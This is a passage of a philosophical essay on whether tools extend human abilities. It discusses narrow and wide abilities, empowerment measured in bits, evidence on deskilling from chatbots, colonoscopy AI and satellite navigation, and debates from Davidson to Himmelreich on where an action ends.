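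A person can have a skill without the narrow ability to exercise it. An accomplished pianist with broken fingers has not forgotten how to play, but she no longer has what it takes to play. Vetter and Jaster (2017) make the same point in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* about drunkenness, which takes away the narrow ability to do a handstand but not the general one. The possibilities for the piano are as follows.

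| Person | Skill | Narrow ability to play | Wide ability to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pianist at a piano | yes | yes | yes |
| Healthy pianist with no piano nearby | yes | yes | no |
| Pianist with broken fingers at a piano | yes | no | no |
| Healthy person who has never learned, at a piano | no | no | no |

Two of these people have a piano in front of them and still cannot play it.

In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) distinguishes local from global abilities. Kittle objects that her global abilities combine two separate features. A person can have them without having an opportunity to use them, and they also cover a wide range of circumstances. He imagines a man called Marvin who can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song. Marvin has this ability even when the song isn't playing, so it doesn't depend on opportunity, but it covers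 a very small range of circumstances. Skills with tools can be like this too. A pianist who could play well only on her own piano at home would still have that ability on the camping trip.

### Why the stick might add no ability at all

We can use these terms to argue that a tool never gives its user a narrow ability. If two women are exact copies of each other and stand under identical apple trees, but only one has a long stick at her feet, then only she can get the apple. Vihvelin holds that two people who are the same inside, and subject to the same laws of nature, have exactly the same narrow abilities. The stick is the only difference between the women, so it has changed only a wide ability.

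Kittle's argument in *Abilities to do otherwise* helps to explain how the woman without a stick can have the same abilities as the woman with one. He thinks that a claim about what someone is able to do is incomplete until we specify the circumstances, which need not be the actual ones. He can jump 1.2 metres on Earth and, by his estimate, could jump about 6.8 metres on the Moon. Going to the Moon would not make his legs stronger. Even on Earth, he has the ability to jump 6.8 metres in lunar gravity. In the same way, both women have the ability to knock down high apples with a long stick, although only one of them has a stick.

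Abilities of this kind may seem too easy to have. A reviewer pointed out to Kittle that on his account he would have the ability to beat a grand slam tennis champion who is anaesthetized, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this. He replies that the ability is real, since a mediocre player has it and someone who has never held a racquet does not, but that it is not the ability to beat a champion. His reply is reasonable, and it also applies to tools. Almost anyone has the ability to cross an ocean when seated in an airliner. The more such an ability depends on circumstances, the less we learn from it about the person.

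The argument from the two women also faces two doubts. First, Clarke notes that "narrow ability" is Vihvelin's technical term, so her principle about exact copies may just be part of its definition. In that case, it is not a discovery that tools cannot add narrow abilities, just as Steinert thinks it is not a discovery that they add to our means. Second, Brey and Vihvelin need not disagree, because a person can gain a means without gaining a narrow ability.

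The other doubt concerns what is inside a person. Suppose that an exact copy of our pianist appeared by chance on a planet where nobody had ever made a piano. According to some theories, what a person can think about depends partly on her history. The copy might then be unable to think about pianos, and so unable to play one intentionally, although her fingers would move in the same way. Clarke mentions this kind of problem in a note. If these theories are right, even a pianist's skill does not depend only on what is inside her.

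### What the user has learned

The argument from the two women compares people who already know how to use a stick, but most tools require some learning, and learning does change a person on the inside. Nobody had the narrow ability to play the piano before Bartolomeo Cristofori built the first ones in Florence around 1700. People have it now because years of practice at pianos have changed their brains and hands, so a pianist keeps the ability even if the piano is destroyed.

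So a piano can give its user a narrow ability by changing her, without being part of that ability. This complicates Lawson's contrast between toys and technical objects. If the owner loses her piano, she loses the capability to fill the room with music, as Lawson would predict. But she keeps the skill she developed on it, as she would with a toy.

How much a user has to learn varies greatly between tools. A lighter takes a minute to master, and the woman under the tree can probably knock down an apple within a few tries, using the aim and balance she already has. A piano takes years. We can roughly estimate how much of an ability belongs to the user by handing the same tool to somebody else. If a stranger does nearly as well, as with a lighter, the tool mostly gave its owner an opportunity. If the stranger can do almost nothing with it, as with a piano, much of the ability was the owner's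 own.

Ordinary speech doesn't separate abilities from opportunities very carefully. Kittle quotes a conversation in which a man mentions a note from his wife, who is in hospital care and can barely use her hands. The doctor is shocked that she can write, and her husband explains that she uses a wand to touch the keys of a specially sensitive computer. The doctor was presumably thinking of writing with a pen. On Kittle's view, she can lack the ability to write with a pen and have the ability to write with a wand and a computer, and neither fact depends on whether the computer is in the room.

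Her case is less unusual than it looks. Nobody writes without a tool, except when tracing letters in sand or on a misted window. We say that a healthy adult "can write" and do not mention the pen, because one is nearly always within reach. We notice that an ability depends on a tool mainly when the tool is rare.

### Making the tool

Now suppose that neither woman has a stick, but a large fallen branch lies under each tree, too bushy to pass between the boughs. This time one woman knows how to snap off the side twigs to make a usable pole, and the other wouldn't think of it. Ten minutes later, the first woman has the apple. Their surroundings were the same, so the difference must lie in the women. By the same reasoning that gave the credit to the stick, the credit now goes to the toolmaker.

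Whether she had the wide ability to get the apple before she touched the branch depends on what we count as an opportunity. On a strict reading she had no opportunity, because she had no stick. But Kittle suggests in a note that an opportunity might include circumstances in which a person could easily get into a position to use her ability. He illustrates Vihvelin's distinction with Selene, a good cyclist who is locked in her house without a key. She has the narrow ability to ride her bicycle but not the wide one. If she had a hairpin and knew how to pick the lock with it, it would seem odd to insist that she was unable to go for a ride.

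On the looser reading, someone who can make a tool from common materials keeps much of the wide ability as she moves from place to place. Suppose an orchard has twenty tall trees. Somebody has left a pole under one of them, and fifteen others each have a fallen branch underneath. A person who can use a pole but not make one can get high apples from only one tree, unless she carries the pole with her. A toolmaker can get them from sixteen trees, or from all twenty if she keeps her first pole.

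The looser reading works much better for some tools than for others. Branches are common, but stone that will take a sharp edge occurs only in certain places. No pianist could make a piano from what she finds at a campsite, and very few could make one in a fully equipped workshop. So the looser reading does not help the pianist on her camping trip, unless we stretch "easily" to cover driving forty miles. Kittle himself says that spelling out what should count is not trivial. It is unclear whether ten minutes' work is easy enough, or a day's, or a year's.

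### Measuring options in bits

One way to make this more precise is to fix a length of time and count what an agent could bring about within it. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure like this, called empowerment, of how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens. They defined outcomes as what the agent's sensors register afterwards, but here it is simpler to use the state of the world.

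Let A be the agent's action and S the state that results. The mutual information between them, I(A; S), is the amount that we learn about the outcome by finding out what the agent did:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is our uncertainty about the outcome before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. We measure both in bits. If there are N equally likely outcomes, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so each extra bit stands for a doubling of the possibilities. Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S) can take when we consider every way in which the agent might distribute her choices among the available actions:

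empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Suppose the woman will take home exactly one apple, and we care only about which one. With her bare hands she can reach four. If she is equally likely to choose any of them, our uncertainty beforehand is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When we find out what she did, no uncertainty remains, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With a long stick she can get any of sixteen apples, and her empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The stick quadruples her options, which adds 2 bits.

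The definition takes a maximum because the measure is supposed to reflect what she could do, and the mutual information also depends on her habits. If she picks her favourite apple half the time, the next a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth of the time each, the mutual information is only 1.75 bits. If she always picks the same one, it is zero, even though she could have picked any of the four.

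Skill also affects the result. Suppose the sixteen apples hang in a ring and she uses the stick for all of them. Half the time she hits the apple she aims at, and half the time she hits the next one to the right. If she aims at each apple equally often, there are 4 bits of uncertainty about which apple will fall. Knowing where she aimed reduces this to 1 bit, because two apples are still equally likely. Her empowerment is therefore 4 − 1 = 3 bits, the same as if she could choose freely among eight apples. Practice would bring it up to 4 bits. If the stick brought down a random apple wherever she aimed, it would by itself give her no empowerment, even though any of the sixteen might fall.

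So far she has chosen a single action. We can also let her choose a sequence of actions and look at the state at the end. The time the sequence takes is the horizon, and it matters a great deal to a toolmaker. Suppose there is only an untrimmed branch on the ground, trimming it takes five minutes, and picking or knocking down an apple takes one. The table compares three people.

| Situation | Empowerment over one minute | Empowerment over ten minutes |
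|---|---|---|
| Finished stick in hand | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Branch on the ground, and hands that can trim it | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Branch on the ground, and hands too weak to trim it | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Over one minute, the toolmaker can do no more than the woman with weak hands. Over ten minutes, the toolmaker can trim the branch and then knock down any of the high apples, so she does as well as someone who had the stick all along. The horizon replaces the vague word "easily" with a number of minutes. We still have to choose that number, and a longer horizon usually raises everyone's score, because in an hour anybody can walk to another tree. Comparisons are fair only if we use the same horizon for everyone.

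The measure ignores know-how, which is a serious gap. It takes the maximum over all sequences of movements an agent could make, whether or not she knows what they would lead to. Someone standing in front of a safe with a six-digit code could press the right six keys, so an open safe is among her possible outcomes even if she doesn't know the code. Likewise, a woman with strong hands who would never think of trimming a branch gets the same 4 bits as the toolmaker. We could correct this by allowing only sequences the agent would know how to choose, which would bring the woman back down to 2 bits. The correction resembles a distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, but she had no control over it.

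Empowerment also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A paintbox that lets its owner choose among sixteen nearly identical greys gives her 4 bits, while a drug that lets a doctor choose whether to cure a fatal disease gives her only 1. Brey's theory starts from people's intentions, and on his account the drug could easily be the greater extension. The number of bits also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If we distinguished only between taking home an apple from the top of the tree and taking home one from the bottom, the stick would raise its user's score from 0 bits to 1.

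The measure also does not distinguish options that come from the agent from options that come from her surroundings. If the wind bent the boughs down until all sixteen apples were within reach of her bare hands, her empowerment would be 4 bits, the same as with the stick. Empowerment measures wide ability, and to find out how much of it is due to the woman, we would still have to put someone else under the same tree.

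## What happens to the unaided ability when a tool takes over?

A pianist keeps the skill she learned at the piano even if the piano is destroyed. Other tools could weaken the user's unaided ability. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years reaches unfamiliar addresses with little trouble, but if her phone dies, she may find her way home less well than she would have before she bought it.

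People may lose a skill because they stop using it when a tool takes over, or never learn it because they had the tool from the start. To show a loss, researchers have to compare people's unaided performance before and after they used the tool. To show that people never learned the skill, they have to compare learners who had the tool with similar learners who did not. Unless researchers assign the tool at random, any difference may have another cause.

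### Plato and McLuhan

Plato gave an early version of this worry in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as a remedy for forgetfulness and ignorance. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on external marks instead of exercising their memories. He adds that they will read a great deal without being taught, and so will seem to know many things they don't.

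McLuhan applied the worry to all technology. He thought that each extension numbs or amputates the faculty it extends. Brey reports that he also thought people who rely too much on their extensions become "servomechanisms" to them. In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan explained the numbing as a defence, drawing on medical research on stress for the idea that the nervous system protects itself by shutting out an overstrained organ. In his account, people invented the wheel when the burden on their feet had grown too heavy, and the invention cut off a function of the foot.

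Some tools probably don't weaken the unaided ability. Brey distinguishes tools that replace an organ from tools that work together with one. A car replaces its driver's legs, which get little exercise while she drives. A telescope works only with an eye, so an astronomer who uses one all night is looking the whole time. If abilities fade through disuse, as Thamus assumed, we should expect the car to do more harm than the telescope.

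### Learning with a chatbot

Some of the best evidence on failure to acquire a skill comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The first group had only their books and notes. The second also had a chatbot based on the language model GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version that held the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints and not answers.

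| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam than students with only books. Students with the version that gave hints did far better in practice than those with only books, and about the same on the exam. Because the school places students in ordinary classes at random, the chatbot very probably caused these differences.

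The chatbot was also often wrong, so it might have taught the students bad mathematics. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the team sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Its mistakes sharply lowered practice scores but had no such clear effect on the matching exam problems. The team concluded that the main problem was students relying on the chatbot instead of working through the problems themselves. These students did not think they had learned less, and the students with the hinting version thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

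The exam came at the end of each session, so it mostly measured what students had failed to learn from an hour's practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with adults who could mostly do the task already. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved a dozen fraction problems, and the others worked without it. Everyone then did three more problems unaided. Those who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the rest, and skipped problems nearly twice as often.

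The first experiment probably overestimated that gap. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass this test by asking the assistant. For a second experiment, they selected people with an unaided test beforehand, and the gap among the 585 who remained shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

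Of the people offered the assistant in the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is only observational. People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the drop is more likely to reflect missed practice and less willingness to make an effort than the loss of a skill, and it may pass just as quickly.

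Other experiments have found that people can learn from similar software. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the people given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, though the difference between the two kinds of hints was not significant. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested students again some time after practice and found marginally significant gains when the tutoring was part of a programme that required several correct answers in a row. In both studies, students still had to produce answers themselves.

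### Doctors who already had the skill

A decline is harder to demonstrate, because it requires studying people who were already good at the task before the tool arrived. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

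The team compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained when the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

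But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The rate for the five female doctors dropped by 15 percentage points, while the drop for the fourteen men was small enough to be due to chance.

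The most puzzling figure is the 25.3% detection rate on days when the software was on, which is higher than on the other days but lower than before the clinics had the software. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software could not fully make up for it, or busier clinics or different patients may have lowered the rate on every day. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months for unrelated reasons. But their experience also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognize an adenoma. If the software did cause the fall, a loss of attention seems more plausible, and the researchers themselves suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused.

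The closest study to a replication found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI software. It counted examinations in which a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was found, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

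| Doctors | Before the software | With it | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After they stopped using it, their rate was no different from before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors barely changed at any stage, although the margin of error allows for a loss of about 5 points. The study had no group of trainees who never used the software, so we can't tell whether the trainees would have improved more by learning the ordinary way.

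In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' use of AI, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing, not an established effect. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the nine main studies Sánchez appraised, supports that caution.

### Satellite navigation

Research on navigation has mostly compared people who already differ in their habits. For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal how much they had used satellite navigation in their lives, then had them find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. Drivers with more lifetime use noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps afterwards. The correlations were mostly around −0.2, so lifetime use accounted for only about 4% of the variation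 between drivers.

Three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most on some of the tests, including map drawing, where the correlation was −0.52. With so few people, though, these estimates are very uncertain.

Bad navigators may simply use satellite navigation more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by showing that heavy users rated their own sense of direction no lower than other people rated theirs. But in their data, these ratings were a poor guide to ability. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves higher did worse on the final trials. So some heavy users may have been poor navigators all along without knowing it.

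Larger studies give the idea little more support. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) had 817 people in the United States study a map and then steer a boat through a virtual landscape. People who relied more on GPS did not do significantly worse. Laura Miola and colleagues combined 18 studies in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* and found that frequent users had poorer mental maps and a poorer sense of direction, but PsyPost describes the associations as very weak.

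There is better evidence for a more modest effect. Dahmani and Bohbot cite several earlier studies in which people who followed a route by satellite navigation learned less about it than people who used a map or had no aid. A driver can fail to learn her way around a new town but keep the ability to do so. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) reports a consistent result: older people who depended more on the device had less confidence in their sense of direction but did no worse on tests of navigation. The paper suggests that these drivers may have developed their skills before the devices became common.

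### What forgetting makes room for

Memory for one thing can interfere with memory for another, so forgetting can be useful. Storm and Stone (2015) tested this with word lists in *Saving-Enhanced Memory*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, twenty students studied ten nouns in one computer file for 20 seconds, closed it, and then studied ten more in a second file. Half the time, they had to save the first file before going on. They remembered more of the second list when they had saved the first file.

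A further experiment with 48 students gave the same result, but the benefit vanished when the experimenters told them the saved file might not be there later. It also vanished when the first file held only two words, as Scientific American reports, presumably because two words are too few to interfere. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2019) found that saving also improves performance on other demanding tasks that follow.

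Thamus was right that people remember less when they rely on an external record, since earlier research had found that saving information makes people worse at recalling it. But he didn't consider what they might do with the memory this freed. A benefit that lasts through the next list of words does not prove that someone who writes everything down will learn more over a lifetime.

### When the loss counts

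Some skills are hardly worth keeping. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and it would make little difference if none could, because calculators are cheap, more accurate and nearly always within reach. Few people know their friends' telephone numbers by heart, which is a problem only if they lose their phones.

We can put this roughly in numbers. Suppose a tool raises someone's score by *g* when she has it and lowers it by *l* when she does not. If she has it for a fraction *p* of her tasks, she comes out ahead on average when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, which means when

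p > l / (g + l)

For the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot, *g* was 13.7 points and *l* was 5.4, so the break-even point is 5.4 / 19.1, or about 28%. A student who could use the chatbot for a third of such problems would score slightly higher on average than one who had never had it. The Polish doctors have no break-even point if we take the figures at face value, because they found fewer adenomas even with the software on.

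However, an average can hide cases where unaided ability still matters. A tool may fail when failure is most dangerous, which is why, as Bastani and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot. A person may also need the old skill to check the tool. A student who cannot do the mathematics cannot spot the half of the chatbot's answers that are wrong. And schools set practice problems to help students learn, so the answers have little value on their own.

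Brey calls a person's own faculties her "inalienable" means. Nobody can confiscate a driver's sense of direction, as they could her phone, but she can let it fade. She then loses some narrow ability, although her wide ability is greater than ever as long as the phone works. It would be odd to deny that the phone extends what she can do just because she has become worse at something she no longer needs to do.

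A loss of unaided ability counts against calling a tool an extension when the tool caused the loss and the user can no longer do things they still have reason to do in situations they are likely to meet, including those where the tool is missing or wrong. For learners, the right comparison is with what they could have done had they learned without the tool, not with what they could do when they first picked it up. By this test, the ordinary chatbot extended what the Turkish students could do during practice but not their mathematical ability, which the practice was meant to improve. The calculator that replaced the slide rule passes easily. The software in the Norwegian clinics helped the less experienced doctors while it was on and did them no measurable harm afterwards, so it was a temporary extension for them.

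## Does an action end at the skin or at the far end of the tool?

When a woman drives a nail into a wall, her arm moves, the hammer moves and the nail goes in. Philosophers disagree about which of these events make up her action. According to the action claim, her action includes the swing of the hammer as well as the movement of her arm.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in his essay "Agency" (1971) that actions stop at the body. Suppose Ruth, the woman with the hammer, also wakes the baby next door. She wakes the baby by driving in the nail, drives in the nail by hitting it, hits it by swinging the hammer, and swings the hammer by moving her arm. This series must stop somewhere, because if she always had to do something else first, she could never start. Davidson called an action primitive if we do not do it by doing something else. Ruth's primitive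 action is moving her arm, and Davidson thought all primitive actions are movements of the body.

Ruth seems to have done five things. Davidson's reasoning implies that she did only one:

1. Ruth moved her arm, and this caused the nail to go in.
2. So in moving her arm, she did something that caused the nail to go in.
3. Doing something that causes a nail to go in is the same as driving it in.
4. So moving her arm and driving in the nail are one action with two descriptions.

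By the same reasoning, moving her arm was also waking the baby. "Driving in the nail" describes the action by one of its effects, but that doesn't make the effect part of the action, just as calling someone "the mother of the bride" doesn't make the bride part of her. Davidson concluded that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." His own example was a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do for the poison to kill him.

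Ruth didn't mean to wake the baby, but Davidson would still count waking the baby as her action because she moved her arm intentionally. He thought an event is someone's action if she did it intentionally under at least one description. If Ruth had been standing idle with the hammer and a friend had knocked her arm against the wall, she would not have moved her arm intentionally under any description, so she would not be the agent of the noise.

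Davidson can therefore agree that Ruth struck the nail, although it was a foot away from her hand, while holding that the striking was just her arm movement. This sounds odder when a tool takes longer to work. If someone sets a mousetrap at ten and it catches a mouse at three, while she is asleep, then on this view she caught the mouse at ten. A defender can reply that she did, but that nobody could describe her action that way until three, much as nobody present at a future president's birth could describe it as the birth of a president.

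### One action or several?

Two other American philosophers, Arthur Danto and Joel Feinberg, thought that Ruth did several things. Danto called actions such as moving an arm "basic", and Feinberg called them "simple". In their view, a simple action causes a complex one, so Ruth's moving her arm caused her driving in the nail. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, sets out this view and defends Davidson against it.

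Fink objects that the movement of Ruth's arm is already enough to make the nail go in. If the movement also caused a separate action of driving in the nail, and that action caused the nail to go in, the nail's going in would have one more cause than it needed. He thinks Danto and Feinberg confused the action of driving in the nail with its effect, the nail's going in.

This objection doesn't rule out the view that driving in the nail is one long event that starts in Ruth's arm and finishes in the wall. Davidson considered this view in the case of the queen and the king. He replied that in moving her hand the queen was already doing something that caused the death, and that killing is nothing more than this. But this reply repeats step 3 of the argument. Someone who believes in the long event will say that driving in a nail is doing something that causes the nail to go in, together with the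 nail's going in. Davidson's argument therefore depends on the premise that an action never includes the effect by which we describe it. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, reject an even earlier assumption, that actions are events at all.

### From the arm to the will

Before Ruth's arm can move, her brain has to send signals and her muscles have to contract. Fink discusses James Montmarquet's objection that the arm's movement is therefore an effect of what she does, just as the nail's movement is. If so, her action takes place deeper inside her.

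Fink answers that "move" has two senses, as in "Ruth moves her arm" and "her arm moves". If someone lifts a sleeping person's arm, the arm moves, but the sleeper hasn't moved it. Only moving one's arm is an action, and this is what Davidson should have meant by a "bodily movement". But for Fink, to move one's arm is to bring about the internal events that make it move. This rescues Davidson's thesis by placing the action under the skin, before the arm moves.

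The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby drew the same distinction in her book *Actions* (1980), where she identified actions with tryings. Her later paper *Agency and Actions* (2004) describes a driver who moves her foot, slams on the brakes and stops the car. These are three descriptions of one action, but the movement of the foot is not an action, because a foot's moving isn't someone doing something. Hornsby still holds that the driver causes the car to stop, and that she can do so because she knows what pressing the pedal will cause.

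McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, uses Davidson's own reasoning against him. A physiotherapist asks a paralysed patient to try to move his arm. He tries, and nothing happens. McGinn compares this to trying to lift a weight that is too heavy. The patient's arm is as much a part of nature as the weight, and its failure to move is just as far beyond his control. So if whatever lies beyond our control is "up to nature", we should conclude that we never do more than try. McGinn also asks what we should say about someone whose arm is partly artificial, or who always carries a gun in his hand. He thinks the line between the body and the rest of nature is arbitrary, unlike the line between the will and the rest.

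Davidson answered ordinary cases of trying by pointing out that trying to do one thing may simply be doing another. Ruth tries to drive in the nail by swinging the hammer, but she doesn't normally have to try to swing it. The paralysed patient is harder for him because the patient does nothing else besides try. Davidson asked readers to interpret "bodily movement" generously, so that it covers standing still and even mental acts such as deciding, and he could therefore count the patient's trying as well. But if trying counts as a bodily movement, the claim that we only ever move our bodies no longer means much.

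McGinn notes that people seldom try to move their bodies. A footballer trying to score thinks about the goal and the goalkeeper, not his leg, but his brain still has to control the leg in detail. McGinn concludes that a human action consists of both the person's trying and the brain's act of setting the muscles going. In Ruth's case, her trying concerns the nail and her brain's act concerns her arm.

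### The hammer as part of the action

If the skin is an arbitrary place to stop, we could also move the boundary of an action outwards. Ford (2018), in *The Province of Human Agency*, argues that Davidson's position has the weaknesses of both its rivals and the strengths of neither. He thinks we have to choose between seeing agency as a power over one's own will and seeing it as a power over the material one is working on, such as an apple one is peeling with a knife. Ford prefers the second view, which he calls materialism. This is the boldest form of the action claim, since it extends Ruth's action past the head of the hammer and into the nail.

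The philosopher Frederick Stoutland reached a similar view through the work of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) did much to found the modern philosophy of action. In a passage that appears in Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world*, he writes that using a hammer is an "extended" bodily movement, a single activity that includes the hammer, rather than a matter of causing the hammer to move. He compares it to walking, which we can do only on a surface. We don't think of walking as leg movements plus their effects on the ground.

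A reader of the blog, Jimmy Doyle, replied with the example of a man skiing on luminous skis on a moonless night. An onlooker who has never seen skiing asks what is making those glowing things move. "The man skiing" is a good answer, so skiing must cause the skis to move after all. Another reader, John Schwenkler, pointed out that Stoutland denied only that acting is *primarily* a matter of causing things outside the body. That is a fair defence, but it makes the disagreement with Davidson much smaller. A third reader, Daniel Lindquist, suggested that Davidson could describe skiing as a bodily movement that people can make only when standing on skis.

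Anscombe may not have held the view. Doyle mentions her example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. She thought moving his arm and poisoning the people inside were one action under different descriptions. Davidson credited her with this idea, and Fink calls it the Davidson–Anscombe thesis.

Stoutland's picture fits hammering better than Davidson's example of the queen does. The queen could do nothing more once the poison had left the vial. Ruth feels the hammer's weight throughout the swing and adjusts her arm to it. She would find it hard to make quite the same movement with an empty hand.

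This difference may help with the main difficulty for materialism. Tschögl (2024), in *Three Fronts of Intentional Action*, argues that Ford has shown that action doesn't end at the skin but can't say where it does end. If the nail is part of Ruth's action, why not the crack in the plaster, or the baby's crying? Davidson's answer may be wrong, but it is at least clear. One possible reply is that an action lasts as long as the agent can guide what is happening. By this test, peeling an apple reaches the apple and throwing a stone ends at the hand. But the test applies equally to tools and bodies. In the last few hundredths of a second of a hammer blow, Ruth has no time to correct the movement of either her arm or the hammer.

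Actions that involve no material are also a problem for materialism. In *Responses*, Steward (2013) replies to an earlier paper by Ford and asks what the other party could be when someone does a calculation in her head. But Steward doesn't think that moving one's body is part of the definition of agency. She imagines a world in which, whenever the wind is in the east, she can move tables as casually as she now moves her arm, and she thinks this would still be agency. Animals always act by changing something in their own bodies, but in her view this is a fact about animals, not about what acting is.

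### When the body does not move

Brain–machine interfaces, which turn signals from a person's brain into commands for a machine, bring Steward's imaginary world somewhat closer. Himmelreich, in *Agency and Embodiment*, uses them to argue against what he calls the Embodiment View. It sets three conditions for being the agent of an action:

- The agent performs the action herself.
- Her body moves when she performs it.
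- Her body is her biological body and nothing else.

Himmelreich doesn't insist that anyone has held all three. He is interested in them because some philosophers have argued that companies and other groups cannot act, since they have no bodies.

He compares two young men who each want to break the window of an old shed. Twin Jim picks up a stone and throws it. Jim has a machine that shoots balls, and he controls it through a brain–machine interface. He keeps still, the machine fires and the window breaks. Himmelreich then reasons as follows:

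1. Breaking the window is an action in Jim's case, because it is one in Twin Jim's case and only the tool is different.
2. Every action has an agent.
3. The agent is either Jim or the machine.
4. The machine has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so it can't be the agent.
5. So Jim is the agent.
6. But Jim's biological body does not move.
7. So according to the Embodiment View, Jim is not the agent.

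Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, and Himmelreich attributes the contradiction to the Embodiment View. He considers the objection that Jim's body did move when he set up and loaded the machine. He answers that Jim could have done all that and then decided not to break the window, so breaking it was a further action. Jim and the machine could not have acted jointly either, because each partner in a joint action needs a mind.

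The first premise is the most doubtful. Himmelreich supports it with the principle that a change of tool should not affect whether there is an action, but this is false as a general rule. Suppose Jim's interface is so sensitive that the machine fires when he merely imagines the window breaking. Then the broken window is an accident, although Twin Jim's was not. Or suppose Jim decides to fire, but the signal crashes the software and the crash sets off the machine, so that he gets what he wanted only by luck. And if he pays a boy to throw a stone, the throw is the boy's action, whatever we say about Jim.

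The principle is much more plausible if the new tool has no mind and responds to the agent's intentions as reliably as the old one. Himmelreich stipulates that Jim controls the machine just as he can control his arm, which rules out all three cases. With this restriction, the first premise seems true, and the Embodiment View fails.

Davidson can still answer this objection, because his idea of a bodily movement is broad enough to include mental acts. He could say that Jim broke the window, and that this action was identical with the mental act of giving the command. But Jim's case then supports Hornsby and McGinn. If Jim's primitive action was a trying, we can ask whether Twin Jim's was too, since the two may have been doing much the same thing until the signals left their brains.

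Himmelreich does not simply discard the Embodiment View. By dropping its conditions one at a time, he obtains three kinds of action.

| Kind | Condition dropped | Who performs the action | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy action | The agent performs the action herself | Someone else | The other person's body | A spokesperson makes a statement for a president |
| Extended action | The agent's body moves | The agent | A machine or another body | Jim fires the machine |
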